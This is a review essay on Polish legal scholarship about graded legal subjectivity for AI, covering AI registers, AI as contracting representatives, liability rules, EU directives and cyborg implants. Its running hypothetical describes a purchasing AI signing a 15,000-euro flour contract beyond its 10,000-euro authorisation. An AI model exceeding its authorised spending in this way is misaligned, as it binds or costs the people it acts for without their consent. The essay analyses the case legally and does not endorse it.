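Księżak and Wojtczak start from the claim that legal subjectivity comes in degrees. They broadly follow the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who describes it as a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers. A legislature can assign these in different combinations, and Polish law already does. A company can own land but cannot marry or adopt a child. A 1997 statute provides that animals are not things, but they are not persons either. Human rights are an exception, because on the prevailing view no legislature can take them away.

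The authors also deny that sentience or reason decides who gets this status. They borrow the philosopher David Chalmers's thought experiment about a "zombie", a being physically identical to a human, molecule for molecule, but with no inner experience. Since nobody could tell a zombie from a human, they argue, the law would have to treat it as a person. They also note that a patient in a coma remains a legal subject and that New Zealand recognises the Whanganui River as one.

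This proves less than they suggest. A court cannot observe consciousness, but it can easily see that someone is human and use that as a substitute, which would explain the coma patient's legal status equally well. They themselves accept that being human is enough for legal subjectivity. The zombie example does show that a lack of consciousness is no conclusive reason to refuse AI every legal power, but companies are a simpler example of this.

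By their own test, an entity becomes a legal subject because it is present in social life and people value it, either for its own sake or because it is useful. It does not have to do anything to qualify. For example, a man in a coma is still someone's brother, and his wife is still that person's sister-in-law. A company has little value for its own sake, but it is so useful that the law gives it rights.

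The authors think that AI already passes this test or soon will. Autonomy is not what matters to them, since a fully self-driving car is still only a means of transport, while a closely supervised chatbot may lead someone to sign a contract or decide against suicide. People also accept robots as company for the elderly, but would worry about an adult who treated a teddy bear as a living friend. This premise was partly a forecast in 2022, but it is now the easiest of their premises to accept.

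In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) conclude that AI should have "punctual, contextual, and limited" subjectivity. It would cover only the activities in which a system's social role justifies it. The same system could therefore be property in one relationship and a legal subject in another.

This argument has a gap, because the authors say they are only describing how the law assigns subjectivity, not who deserves it, yet they conclude that AI should have some. Usefulness can justify that conclusion, but only if the new status serves a purpose that existing law serves badly. The purpose they describe in most detail is making contracts.

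### Registration and the power to contract

Księżak and Wojtczak's running example is a refrigerator that learns its owner's habits and orders food. If the owner's girlfriend is coming to dinner, it may order a French cheese that is popular in the couple's social circle. The owner may be asleep or drunk when it does so, and may never have heard of the cheese. Księżak and Wojtczak think it is untrue that the owner made this decision and the refrigerator passed it on. They would treat the refrigerator as the owner's representative.

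A representative makes its own declaration of intent, which seems to require a will. The authors reply that courts infer intent from outward conduct. At old Polish horse markets, for example, buyer and seller closed a deal without a word, by spitting on their hands and shaking. They think people need consciousness to control and report their decisions, but an AI system could do without it if it recorded how it reached its decisions, much as a company keeps minutes of its meetings. But the authors doubt that AI can ever be fully explainable, so this condition may be harder to meet than the rest of their proposal suggests.

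Representatives have also always been persons, but Księżak sees no need for this because the rights and duties under the contract go to the AI's user. Polish law gives this view some support. A sixteen-year-old needs a parent's consent to buy a laptop on credit, but can validly buy one as an adult's representative without that consent.

Under the proposal, every AI system would appear in a public register, with its purpose, technology and risks. Once registered, a system meant to make contracts would have capacity for juridical acts, but only within its stated purpose. Anyone dealing with the system could look up its entry and rely on it, as a house buyer relies on the land register. Unregistered systems would be illegal and would be destroyed, and their contracts would be void.

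They are more lenient with companies. If a firm registered to trade in exotic wood sells something else, the sale is usually still valid. They want a stricter rule for AI because people dealing with an unknown system cannot tell how it works or who is responsible for it.

This would require an enormous register. The EU's AI Act requires registration only for certain high-risk systems, and does so to monitor them, not to establish which contracts are valid. Developers also change their systems constantly, so an entry may be out of date within months.

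### An order for 15,000 euros

Suppose a bakery uses a purchasing system whose registered purpose is to buy supplies for businesses. The bakery authorises it to spend up to 10,000 euros on flour, but the system signs a 15,000-euro contract with a mill.

Buying flour is within the registered purpose, so the system had the capacity to make the contract, but it exceeded the bakery's authorisation. Księżak and Wojtczak apply the ordinary rules on representatives who act without authority in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European scholars published in 2009. The contract does not bind the bakery, apparently not even for the first 10,000 euros. The bakery can still ratify it, and might want to if flour has since become more expensive. Once the mill learns that the system exceeded its authority, it can set a reasonable deadline, after which the bakery can no longer ratify.

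If the bakery refuses and the mill has to sell the flour elsewhere for 13,000 euros, the mill has lost 2,000. A human representative would owe the mill that sum. The authors offer lawmakers three ways to cover the loss when there is no human representative. The system could pay from its own assets, an insurer could pay, or the user, provider or producer could be liable in damages. For the last option they prefer liability without fault or a presumption of fault, because fault would be hard to prove.

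Under the model code, however, the mill gets nothing if it knew about the limit or should have known. The code is meant to let people read a system's powers from the register and from the system itself. If the mill could have found the 10,000-euro limit that way, a court might well say it should have checked, and the register would then hurt the party it was supposed to protect.

If the register itself limited the system to contracts of 10,000 euros, the contract would instead be void and the bakery could not ratify it. Whoever put the system on the market or into service would be responsible for the consequences. If the bakery had known and agreed, lawmakers could choose to treat the system as the bakery's tool and hold the bakery to the contract. The contract would also be void if the system overspent because of hacking, wrong data or a serious malfunction. These may be the causes of most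 real overspending, in which case the rules on ratification would rarely apply.

This may not require a new legal subject. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafted a 2005 convention on electronic contracts, took the view that the person for whom a computer runs should ultimately be responsible for its messages. The bakery would then probably owe 15,000 euros, and the mill would not have to check anything. Księżak and Wojtczak reply that this suits a vending machine, but not a system whose choices its user cannot predict. They are most convincing about mistake and fraud, where a court may need to examine what information the system had. They are less convincing about an ordinary purchase, because the bakery chose the system and profits from it, so it is not obvious that the mill should bear the risk of overspending.

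### Inheritance, personal interests and fault

Księżak returns to his older subjects when he considers what happens to a system after its user dies. By default, the system's authorisation ends. A business owner could arrange for it to go on trading until the heir decides otherwise. If the user falls into a coma, the authorisation stands until a court or another competent body cancels it.

The book's chapter on property also covers succession to a personalised AI, one that has adapted to a particular user. This is awkward to inherit because property passes to the heirs, while personal interests end at death. The licence to use an assistant looks like property, but the information it has learned about the dead person's health and friendships is harder to classify.

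An AI system would have only the personal interests that the law expressly gave it. Księżak and Wojtczak rule out a right to exist or to copy itself, so an authorised human could delete any system, however useful. They do accept a right of authorship, which would mainly limit what people can claim. If the law named a system as the author of a picture, its user could not claim to be the author, even if the system could not sue anyone.

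Humans may also have personal interests in an AI, in which case the right belongs to the human. Courts in France and Belgium have compensated owners for emotional loss when someone killed their pet. The authors can imagine a person blocking the shutdown of a care robot on similar grounds, and they warn that resetting a system that has been helping a suicidal person could endanger that person's life.

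The authors build on the rules for human representatives to deal with knowledge and fault. If a system buys a property for a client and detects that it belongs to a third person, the law should treat the client as knowing this too, a rule they take from a 1983 study by Biruta Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska. If the refrigerator buys food very cheaply from a seller it has identified as being in economic distress, the seller could cancel the contract even though the owner knew nothing. Courts would interpret ideas such as good faith and guilt in light of the purpose for which the system was registered.

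### Would makers escape liability?

The best-known objection to legal status for AI is that manufacturers would lose a reason to be careful if the robot were liable in their place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, raised this objection in 2017. An open letter with 285 signatories made similar objections in April 2018, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt reported the same worry in 2019. The European Parliament, which had suggested the idea of electronic persons in 2017, declared in October 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality.

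Księżak and Wojtczak reply that the people who profit from a system could be made to fund it, and that lawmakers could require insurance whose price depends on how often the system fails. Victims would then have one defendant and would not need to work out whether the producer, the trainer or the data supplier was to blame. They add that AI should cause less damage than humans do. This does not answer the objection, since even a fairly safe product can have a careless maker. Their insurance argument is better, but insurance keeps pressure on makers only if makers pay the premiums, and Księżak and Wojtczak leave open whether users, providers or even the AI itself would pay. Having a single defendant would also do little for victims if that defendant ran out of money.

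Other critics doubt that the law needs a new person. According to *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence*, a 2019 European Commission document took this view because existing persons could bear the responsibility. The Polish government was sceptical in 2018 because nobody had explained how an independent AI would pay compensation or whether it would need a register. The 2023 book offers an answer to both questions.

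Widło (2024), in *Tortious Liability for Using Artificial Intelligence*, cites the book when defining AI but assigns liability to people and companies. He would hold producers and sellers liable regardless of fault, and programmers and users only if they are at fault.

EU lawmakers have stayed close to this position, although they have dropped part of their plan. The AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue. Widło explains that it would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume a causal link. This would have helped claimants because it can be very hard to prove what an opaque system caused, a problem Księżak and Wojtczak examined in a joint article in 2021. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

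The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) did become law. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without fault, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A person injured by a defective care robot can therefore sue its maker, and the robot does not need assets of its own. The mill cannot recover its 2,000 euros under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. National law still largely governs claims based on fault.

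### When the AI is part of a person

The 2023 proposals work only if a court can distinguish the user from the AI system. In his 2024 book on cyborgs, Księżak asks what happens when a court cannot tell them apart.

He begins with the boundary between persons and things. Many laws, including those on criminal procedure, distinguish between what is inside a person and what is outside. Księżak doubts that location should decide what counts as part of a person. He quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's remark in the US Supreme Court case *Riley v. California* (2014) that a visitor from Mars might take mobile phones for part of human anatomy. If the law went by what a device does for the mind, breaking someone's phone might sometimes count as injuring them. Księżak recognises that treating outside technology as part of the mind would cause a legal revolution, so he concentrates on closely integrated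 devices.

An implant might prompt a decision without its user noticing. If the user then accepts an offer, it is unclear whose intent the acceptance expresses. The 2023 book's approach would often be enough for the other party, who heard a human say yes and could reasonably rely on it. The approach is less helpful if the user later claims to have made a mistake. A court would then have to decide whether the mistake was the user's or the implant's, and registering the implant's purpose would not settle that.

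The availability of enhancements can also raise the standard of care that the law expects, as in Księżak's example of a doctor. If most surgeons had an implant that detected internal bleeding early, a surgeon without one might be negligent for missing bleeding that surgeons were not previously expected to notice. Better hospital equipment already raises the standard of care, but using it doesn't require doctors to have surgery. Making it negligent to refuse an implant would pressure doctors to give up the control over their own bodies that personal rights are supposed to protect.

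People without enhancements may need protection from those who have them. Księżak compares the unenhanced to consumers, whom the law protects in their dealings with businesses, and suggests that this need might lead to a special law for non-cyborgs.

He also treats legal subjectivity as a spectrum and keeps AI in a subservient role. He asks how far a cyborg's subjectivity extends, though he admits the question seems nonsensical at first, and whether someone who is half human and half AI could vote, govern or judge.

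A spectrum is hard to reconcile with human equality. *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence* sets out the traditional position that all human beings have legal capacity because of their dignity, whatever their age or mental state. If a machine could add to a person's legal status, everyone without the machine would have less. The 2023 book has a related weakness, since social value is a worrying basis for the status of people whom society does not value. Księżak and Wojtczak count Roman slaves as limited legal subjects, while the article cites them as people whom the law denied legal capacity.

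The proposed safeguards are that being human is always enough for subjectivity and that no legislature can take human rights away. These guarantee a minimum but not equality above it. Księżak's comparison with consumers offers a better solution. A consumer and a professional trader can have the same legal capacity even though the law protects the consumer more. Courts could protect an unenhanced buyer in the same way without ranking anyone's subjectivity.
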